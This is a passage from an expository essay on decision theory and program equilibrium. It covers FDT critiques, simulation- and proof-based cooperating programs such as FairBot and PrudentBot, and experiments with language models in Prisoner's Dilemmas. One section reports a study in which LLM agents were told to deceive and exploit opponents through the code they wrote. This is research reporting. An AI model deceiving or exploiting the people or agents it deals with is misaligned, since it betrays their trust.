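Column earns 1 more by taking advantage, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and protects itself, so each gets 2. If Row could count on Column to repay trust by holding back, Row would get 4 and Column 3. McClennen thought that a rational Column could resolve to hold back and then do so, without anything forcing it to. Greene quotes McClennen's description of rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability".

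Gauthier thinks one should honour an assurance only if one expects to end up better off than if one had given none. If I promise to meet you tomorrow, forgetting that I need the day to prepare for an important interview, he thinks I should break the promise. But if I offer you $100 for something that is worth $100 to me, he thinks I should pay, even if you would have sold it for $50.

If we extend that rule from assurances to other plans, it supports drinking the toxin, since a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. It also lets Parfit's threat-ignorer give in to the deadly threat. But it counts against paying in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed heads, because the agent is then $10 worse off than if it had never been willing to pay. Before the toss, an agent would want to be willing to pay, so the rule does not make it reflectively consistent on every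 fair problem. Gauthier himself concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them always makes one's life go best, because agents deliberate at different times.

### The bomb in the left box

The objections so far have defended CDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that FDT, which is supposed to pass the test, makes a far worse recommendation than either of its rivals.

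You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict your choice. If she expected you to take Right, she put the bomb in Left; otherwise she put no bomb there. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and she wrote a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict you again.

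CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your decision function had output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have output it too, and there would have been no bomb. A policy of taking Right costs $100 for certain, while a policy of taking Left kills you with a probability of one in a trillion trillion. If utility is proportional to money, Left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

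MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain of its situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and FDT violates it.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, replies in a comment on the essay that one should judge policies by the prior probabilities used to construct the problem. He says that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of putting agents into it. If the predictor examines a trillion trillion people who would take Left, on average one burns and the others each save $100.

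MacAskill finds it odd to judge choices by a prior. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Surely he should choose hummus. Demski agrees, because choosing whichever sandwich you have found you prefer is also the best policy when judged by the prior. That answers the sandwich case, but Bomb is harder because the policy of taking Left benefits you only in situations that you can see you are not in.

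A reader of MacAskill's essay points out that the conflict also depends on whether the simulated person sees a bomb, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If the simulated person sees no bomb, the best policy, which UDT also recommends, is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The simulated person takes Left, so you would see a bomb only if the predictor had made a mistake, and you would then pay $100 and live. UDT recommends taking Left and burning only if the simulated person also sees a bomb. In that case, someone who sees the bomb and would take Left is almost certainly in the simulation, where taking Left saves the real person $100. The reader thinks this version does count against UDT as a theory for humans, though not for AIs. A selfish person can reason that the choice won't matter to him if he is simulated, and that Left will kill him if he is real, so he should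 take Right.

Bomb does not show that FDT is reflectively inconsistent, even if taking Left is a mistake. Before the prediction, an FDT agent wants to be someone who would take Left, and it still approves of taking Left when it sees the bomb. Before the predictor ran the simulation, a CDT agent would also want to commit itself to Left, because that would save it $100 at almost no risk. The theories disagree only once the agent sees the bomb. Someone who finds it obvious that the agent should then take Right has a reason to reject premise 3, since on that view a rational agent can want beforehand to be one that would act irrationally.

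### Whose decision, and which procedure?

Schwarz makes a similar objection about blackmail. In his example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain never to face such a situation again. Schwarz says that you would be insane not to pay. He grants that FDT agents receive fewer threats, but says that avoiding this threat "isn't on the table". He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

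In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he has children. FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents, who remain childless.

A commenter replies that the story can't work if every father is certain to decide as his son does, because each generation would have children only because the previous one did, and some ancestor must have lacked that reason. Schwarz answers that he meant the match between father and son to be merely likely. The two sides seem to be choosing a procedure for different agents. Someone choosing for the whole family line might well pick FDT, so that there would be later generations at all, while someone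 choosing only for the son would pick CDT, since nothing about the son affects what his father did.

MacAskill also doubts that FDT recommends one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor might look only at nationality, for example, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Nothing in that prediction resembles the agent's decision function, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a later defence, derives one-boxing from the assumption that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function, but that assumption fails here. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of FDT's appeal, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

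A very small difference could also separate the two kinds of case. Suppose a brain lesion makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money appears because someone looks at brain scans and fills the box for people with the lesion. If this person counts as a predictor, FDT recommends taking one box. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in which the intermediary between the lesion and the money gradually becomes more sophisticated, and finds it implausible that the rational choice should suddenly change at some point in the series.

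He even doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function. A foreign calculator might work like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the same function in different notation if the sign means "positive" there, but a different function if the sign means "negative". Demski accepts that the problem is deep, but says that other theories face similar problems when they apply to agents that are computer programs. Two identical source files are an easier case than the two calculators, if the machines running them interpret them in the same way.

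### Three separate questions

Much of this dispute mixes up what it is rational to do, what kind of agent it is best to build, and what self-modifying agents will turn themselves into. MacAskill notes that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly compare procedures, by measuring how well agents do if they follow FDT, whereas CDT and EDT are proposals about which acts are right. He suggests using CDT to assess acts and agents separately. One can then say that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act, but that it is best to be someone who cooperates if other people can tell what sort of person one is.

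Even by CDT's own standard, the questions have different answers. In the earlier example, two predictors each offer Newcomb's boxes at noon. One examined the agent at 6 a.m. and the other at 8 a.m. A designer chooses the agent's code before 6, while an agent that can rewrite itself does so at 7.

| Question, judged by CDT | 6 a.m. predictor | 8 a.m. predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What is it rational to do at noon? | Take both boxes | Take both boxes |
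| What should the designer build? | An agent that takes one box | An agent that takes one box |
| What will a CDT agent turn itself into at 7? | An agent that takes both boxes | An agent that takes one box |

An agent that keeps using CDT until noon gets $2,000, far less than either of the others. A defender of CDT can consistently accept this and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act at noon, but this position gives a programmer no reason to build an agent that uses CDT.

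The best agent to build needn't use FDT either. MacAskill expects it to rely mostly on rules of thumb, because no real agent could do the calculations these theories require, and he thinks the right rules depend on what the world is like. Schwarz would build a CDT agent with different goals. If each player in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma valued the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating would be worth 4 and defecting 3 when the other cooperates, and cooperating would be worth 3 and defecting 2 when the other defects, so CDT would recommend cooperating. A CDT agent with enough pride would also refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, which Schwarz thinks hardly matters in a world like ours. Taking both boxes matters more for programs whose source code other people can copy and study.

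## Commitments that depend on another program's text or simulated behaviour

When players can read each other's programs, they can write commitments into their own, and these commitments can refer to the other players' programs. Game theorists study such commitments through program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs and then acts for that player. In a program equilibrium, no player gains by being the only one to switch programs.

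Oesterheld credits R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with showing that programs which read each other can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later showed the same result. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the paper's example, two programmers face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each submits a program that decides whether to open some private disk space to the public.

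### Cooperating with exact copies

All four authors use the rule of the four-line program described earlier, which cooperates if the opponent's text equals its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, even a program that always cooperates, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

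Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. Letting programs read each other makes cooperation a stable outcome, but mutual defection remains one too.

The cooperative equilibrium requires the players to agree on every character. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from 2026, Oesterheld imagines one programmer who writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". They had the same idea, but their programs defect against each other. Either could raise the payoff from 1 to 2 by adopting the other's text. If both do so at once, they swap texts and their programs defect again.

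Looser tests of an opponent's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which programs searched their opponents for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### What matching texts can enforce

Tennenholtz proved that the same method works in any game with finitely many players and acts. His theorem uses each player's minimax value, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best response to that is to defect too. Tennenholtz's theorem states that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

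1. The players could produce those payoffs by each choosing an act or randomising independently between acts.
2. Every player gets at least their minimax value.

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

To prove it, Tennenholtz writes one long program for everybody to submit. It lists the part each player should play and how the others should act to hold any one player to their minimax value. The program compares the submitted texts. If they all match, it plays its own part, and if one differs, it punishes the player who submitted it. The programs contain no loops, so they always halt.

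Many of the resulting bargains are unequal. Suppose the agreed text requires the first player to always cooperate and the second to cooperate 60% of the time. The first gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and the second gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The first player has no reason to submit a different program, because the second player's program would then always defect and the first player would get at most 1. The theorem allows this arrangement as long as the second player cooperates at least half the time. It gives no reason to expect an equal bargain, or any cooperation at all.

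### Running the opponent

A less fragile program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The obvious way to do this is to run the opponent's program on one's own text and copy the result. This works if only one player does it, because the other player then knows that its cooperation will be returned. But if both do it, each program runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither produces an answer.

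Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by giving the program a small chance ε of cooperating without looking:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent on this program's text, and do what it does
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each program cooperates at once with probability 10%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent, which follows the same rule. The chance of reaching n simulations is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for n = 50 and approaches zero as n grows, so the process halts with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9. The innermost run cooperates, the run that started it copies that answer, and so on back to the real program. Both programs therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

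A program that always defects can exploit only the first line. It gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. If ε is below 1/2, that is less than the 2 it could get by cooperating.

An opponent might also try cooperating only some of the time. Let *c* be the probability that it cooperates against this program. The opponent receives the same text whether it is running in a simulation or in the real game, so *c* is the same in both, and Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating itself. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

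1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c

When ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff rises with *c*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. If ε were 0.6, a constant defector would get 2.2 and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's later note, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator, so ε can be as high as 2/3.

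A small ε limits losses to defectors, against whom the program gets 1 − ε, but it makes the simulations longer. At ε = 0.01, two such programs run 99 simulations each on average. Oesterheld suggests that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of this work.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. He shows how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, provided they look only at the opponent's last move. Extra spaces and renamed variables in the opponent's code don't affect such a program, because they don't change what the opponent does. It can also cooperate with programs that rely on proofs instead of simulations, but not reliably with the copy-matching program, which defects against every text but its own.

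Oesterheld's program also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could get 3 by defecting against them. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, finds this a pity. Oesterheld is less sure, because the other player may have submitted an unconditional cooperator as part of a strategy. For example, that player might have chosen at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. If the two are equally likely, a program that always defects gets 3 from the first and 1 from the second, which is no better on average than getting 2 from each through mutual cooperation. Another program could check how players treat the second program, and so on. But if most unconditional cooperators are not part of such a strategy, this is not much of a reason to cooperate with them.

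### More than two players

In a three-player game, each program has two opponents to simulate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that Oesterheld's program may then never halt. At ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and the whole process has a one in nine chance of ever finishing.

A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but this may not reveal whom to punish. In an example from the paper, players 2 and 3 can each gain 5 by defecting, and each of the others then loses 3. Player 1 can transfer 3 from either of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may only be responding to a defection by player 3, in which case punishing player 2 would reward player 3.

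Cooper and colleagues have each program decide how deep its simulations will go before it starts any. The program reads a list of random numbers until it finds one below ε and counts the numbers before it. If the count is zero, it plays an opening move. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs, including its own, with shortened versions of the list, so that each has a smaller count. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game, which shows who defected first. In the three-player example, a defector gains 5 but loses 3 to player 1's punishment and 3 more when the remaining player defects in return. Defecting therefore leaves a player worse off if ε is below 1/6.

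These programs halt with probability 1 because every simulation has a smaller count than the run that started it. They can still take very long because they repeat many simulations. If they store and reuse results, their average running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

The payoffs that the programs can enforce depend on whether they all read the same random list. If they do, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax value, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. This result is close to Tennenholtz's theorem but does not rely on comparing the programs' texts. If each program has a private list, the programs cannot sustain some of these payoffs.

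The paper illustrates this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if at least two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Suppose that pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that is the same in every simulation a given opponent runs. Each of the other pirates then detects a defection with probability at most 3/4. Because their lists are private, these detections are independent of each other and of whether pirate 1 defects in the real game.

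If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, for an average of 13. Altogether this gives

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. Responding with defection instead would leave pirate 1 with about 10.66, which is still too much. With a shared list, the other two see the same history and hire their lawyers together, so full cooperation can be stable.

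Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot make full cooperation stable here. The result excludes programs that punish others by refusing to halt. The proof depends on how many layers of simulation each program runs. If pirate 1 defects only when running at least *t* layers, pirate 2 can detect this only by running at least *t* + 1. To deter a pirate 1 that runs *t* or more layers at least 3/4 of the time, pirate 2 must run *t* + 1 or more layers at least 3/4 of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect in the same way, and to deter it, pirate 1 must run *t* + 2 or more layers at least 3/4 of the time. The required number of layers keeps growing without limit, which is impossible for programs that halt.

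This difficulty doesn't arise in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooper and colleagues show that private randomness is enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' acts, provided the payoffs don't require coordinated random choices. The payoffs here are sums of this kind, as shown earlier in the formula for Oesterheld's program.

Even with two players, the number of simulations can matter. In a trust game from the same paper, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once, and sends the money if the simulation returns the $4. If player 2's program is greedy with probability *g*, player 2 gets

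(1 − g)(2 + 4g)

on average. At *g* = 1/4 this is $2.25, which beats the $2 that player 2 gets by always being fair. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 gets (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is never more than $2. Being fair is then a best response. The programs that draw a depth from a random list can't sustain this outcome, although a very simple pair of programs can.

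### The designer's approval and the program's

A program equilibrium is stable from the designers' standpoint because neither designer could get a higher payoff by submitting a different text, given the other's text. Even a designer who uses CDT can reason this way, because the choice of text causes the other program to cooperate or defect.

A submitted program may not evaluate its own rule. Filan notes that the copy-matching program doesn't calculate expected utility, because its author hard-coded the rule. We can ask whether such a program is reflectively consistent only if we give it goals and a way of judging its rule.

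Suppose we add a CDT routine to Oesterheld's program that checks the program's answer before it is output. The simulation shows that the opponent cooperates, but under CDT defecting is still worth 1 more, so the routine changes the answer to "defect". An opponent that simulates the modified program will then defect as well, which gives the designer a reason to leave the routine out. By CDT's standards, the hard-coded rule is therefore a useful commitment for the designer, even though following it is a mistake for the program.

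An FDT agent needs no such commitment against Oesterheld's program. The formula above shows how an opponent's payoff changes when *c* changes in the simulated and real runs together. A designer makes that change by editing the opponent's text. An FDT agent treats its choices in all those runs as outputs of one function, so it makes the same comparison when it acts, and cooperates whenever ε is below 1/2. A CDT agent holds the simulated runs fixed while it considers the real one, unless it thinks it may be in a simulation.

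The copy-matching program defects against an FDT agent whose text differs from its own, whatever that agent would do, so the agent also defects and gets 1. The agent's designer could have got 2 by submitting a copy of the program instead. This doesn't count against FDT if reflective consistency covers only fair problems, which exclude games against copy-matchers. A game against a program that simulates its opponent is closer to a fair problem, because that program treats opponents that behave alike the same way.

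All of this assumes that an agent can't secretly replace its code after others have read it. If the code includes instructions for replacing itself, a simulation can run those instructions too, and the opponent can respond to the result.

### Programs adjusted by learning

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which training usually changes a little at a time. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study program games of this kind. In their simplest model, each player chooses a number θ between −5 and 5, and player *i* cooperates with probability

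σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, rising from one to the other, and θⱼ is the other player's number. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in whatever direction increases its own payoff.

With a large enough γ, a player that lowers its number loses more from the other's reduced cooperation than it gains by cooperating less. Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for exploiting a cooperator and *S* for being exploited. Players who start near θ = 0, where each cooperates half the time, move towards cooperation when γ is above

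γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

The threshold is 1/2 for payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. Todorov and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, which give a threshold of 3/7, or about 0.43. Their simulations match this value closely.

Passing this threshold doesn't make the cooperative result stable. At γ = 0.7, if both players have reached θ = 5, they almost always cooperate and get about 3 each. If one of them then jumps to −5, it cooperates only 18% of the time while the other still cooperates 82% of the time, and its payoff rises to about 3.94. Small adjustments led both players to cooperate, but a designer comparing all the available values of θ would choose a different one. At γ = 1.5, the same jump would leave the player cooperating 92% of the time with an opponent that cooperates only 8% of the time, and the paper's search over the whole range finds no profitable change. So the fact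 that an agent learned to cooperate doesn't show that it would choose to keep cooperating.

In these simulations the researchers fixed the coupling in advance. When they used small neural networks that also had to learn how to respond to the other player's number, those that started with no coupling did not reliably learn to cooperate.

### Language models as programmers and as players

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* puts language models in the designer's position. The researchers first tested whether models could understand strategic code. They asked whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and ran the programs to find the correct answers. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88.0% of the time after they removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% of the time after they also replaced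 the remaining names with meaningless strings. So it mostly followed what the code did and did not depend much on names like "TitForTat". Models did worse on programs that make random choices, which is a drawback if they need to recognise a program like Oesterheld's.

In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. The programs could read each other's code and played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

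The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation and used direct imitation the most. This suggests that reading code can help honest programmers protect themselves. However, all the agents used the same model, and a more capable deceiver might do better against a weaker reader. The agents could also rewrite their programs after every match, so a program that did well against last round's opponent was not necessarily in equilibrium with the next one.

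Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, instead asked models to choose an act themselves. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled ten decisions for each score in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

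Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning mostly described cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests, and seldom appealed to the total welfare of both players. At high scores, up to 96% of the responses argued that similar reasoners will reach the same decision. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does, even at a score of 100%. The models had not committed to cooperating in advance, so most of them endorse cooperating with a player much like themselves at the moment of choice, which a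 CDT agent would not do.

It is less clear whether the models were responding to real similarity. Three of them cooperated in some samples when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. A player who could choose which score to report might exploit such models, much as the tournament winner exploited programs that searched for friendly words.

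Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium concept for similar players. Let *b* be the probability that if one player abandons the current strategy for another, the other player does the same. A strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no player would gain by abandoning it, allowing for this probability. If both players currently cooperate, a player that switches to defection expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

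This is no better than 2 when *b* is at least 1/2. When *b* is 0 the concept reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1 it requires the best strategy that all the players could share.

The threshold of 1/2 and the 75% that Lewis's formula gives for an EDT agent in the same game measure different things. Lewis's formula uses the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Two players who decide by tossing separate coins will match half the time, though neither follows the other. Suppose a model sees a similarity score of 60%. If it takes this as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8, so it should defect. If it takes the score as *b* and starts from mutual cooperation, continuing to cooperate is worth 2 and defecting 1.8, so it should cooperate.

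## Commitments that depend on proofs about another program

Two programs that simulate each other need a way to avoid running forever, such as Oesterheld's small chance of cooperating without simulating the opponent. A program can instead search for a proof of what its opponent will do. If two programs each cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate, both will find one, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

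### Provability and Löb's theorem

The usual setting is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms about whole numbers together with the rules of logic. A proof in PA is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so a computer can check it. Since any text can be coded as a number, PA can express statements about programs and its own proofs. Logicians write ⊢ P when PA proves P, and □P for the arithmetic sentence meaning that a PA proof of P exists. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that ⊢ P is a claim about PA made from outside it, whereas □P is a sentence that PA can use in a proof.

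Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* lists three properties of provability, where the arrow means "if … then":

- (a) If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P. When PA proves something, it also proves that it has a proof.
- (b) ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). A proof of P → Q and a proof of P combine into a proof of Q.
- (c) ⊢ □P → □□P. PA can itself carry out the reasoning behind (a).

One might also expect PA to prove □P → P for every P, since whatever has a proof ought to be true. But Löb showed that PA proves this only for sentences that it proves anyway:

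**Löb's theorem.** If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

Löb's proof resembles a well-known paradox, which the Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, illustrates with Santa Claus. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then, by X, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. So X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable". This avoids the paradox because the argument then needs an extra assumption, □P → P, to get from a proof of P to P.

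Suppose, then, that PA proves □P → P. By the same trick that lets a program contain its own text, we can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". PA proves each of these lines:

```
1. S ↔ (□S → P)        by construction
2. □S → □(□S → P)      from 1, by (a) and (b)
3. □S → (□□S → □P)     from 2, by (b)
4. □S → □□S            by (c)
5. □S → □P             from 3 and 4
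6. □S → P              from 5 and the assumption □P → P
7. S                   from 6 and 1
8. □S                  from 7, by (a)
9. P                   from 6 and 8
```

Lines 2 to 5 show that anyone with a proof of S could turn it into a proof of P. Together with the assumption, this gives line 6, which is equivalent to S. PA therefore proves S, and P follows.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, that is, that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it proves 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

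### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study FairBot, a program that cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less obvious. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, and neither program has an instruction to go first. The two FairBots may be written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

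1. If PA proves B, FairBot 1 finds the proof and cooperates, so □B → A. Likewise □A → B. PA can prove both of these from the programs' code.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" is provable, □A and □B are both true.
3. By step 1, A and B are then true as well. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

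Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The derivation uses Löb's theorem and what each program would do if it found a proof, without assuming that either will cooperate.

Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 1, and one who switches to a program that cooperates gets at most 2. Unlike the copy-matching program, FairBot doesn't require its opponent to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories, as long as the theories share a suitable core.

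A FairBot that uses a false theory can still be exploited. Suppose it searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is false, but it is consistent if PA is. Its opponent cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, so it always defects. The FairBot proves that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0.

FairBots pose the same difficulty for CDT as identical twins do. According to CDT, each FairBot would gain 1 by defecting. But that gain is never available because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

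Groups can cooperate on the basis of proofs without using Löb's theorem. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* relies on a lemma by James Payor instead, and estimates that this makes the proofs about three times more efficient. The argument for the lemma needs no sentence that refers to itself. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose each member cooperates if it can prove □x → x, which *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes as the statement that the group is trustworthy. A proof of x would also prove □x → x, since a conditional with a true conclusion is true. Every member would then cooperate, which makes x true. This reasoning is itself a proof of □x → x, so every member finds it and cooperates.

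### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have got 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra 1. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

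PA+1 is PA with one more axiom, which states that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot does as well as FairBot against the other three opponents in this table:

| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 |
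| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger theory to verify that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. The consistency of PA therefore implies that FairBot's search fails. PA+1 can prove that the search fails, but PA can't, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it could never verify that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would defect against copies of itself for the same reason.

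Once a proof in PA+1 satisfies the second condition, PA can prove that this proof exists, because checking a particular proof is a finite calculation. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. The same circularity arises between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem resolves it in the same way.

Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, programs whose choices depend entirely on what is provable about the opponent's choices. They prove that such a program must check how the opponent treats some third program if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Suppose it checks only how the opponent treats it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. The program cannot distinguish them, so it cooperates with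 both.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a facetious example. You have a cold and would prefer to stay at home and not infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but you know it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to return the favor to a virus. The example is persuasive for viruses, which don't respond to predictions of what people will do, but less so if, as Oesterheld suggests, some players submit unconditional cooperators to see who exploits them.

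No modal agent does best against every opponent. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, a third cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot gets a payoff of 1 against it and CooperateBot gets 2. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no precise criterion for excluding such opponents.

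### When proofs must be short

FairBot as defined searches through proofs of every length, so if there is no proof to find, it never stops. A usable version needs a limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study two programs that search all proofs of up to *k* characters:

```
DupocBot(k): if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with me: cooperate
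             otherwise: defect

CupodBot(k): if there is a proof that the opponent defects against me: defect
             otherwise: cooperate
```

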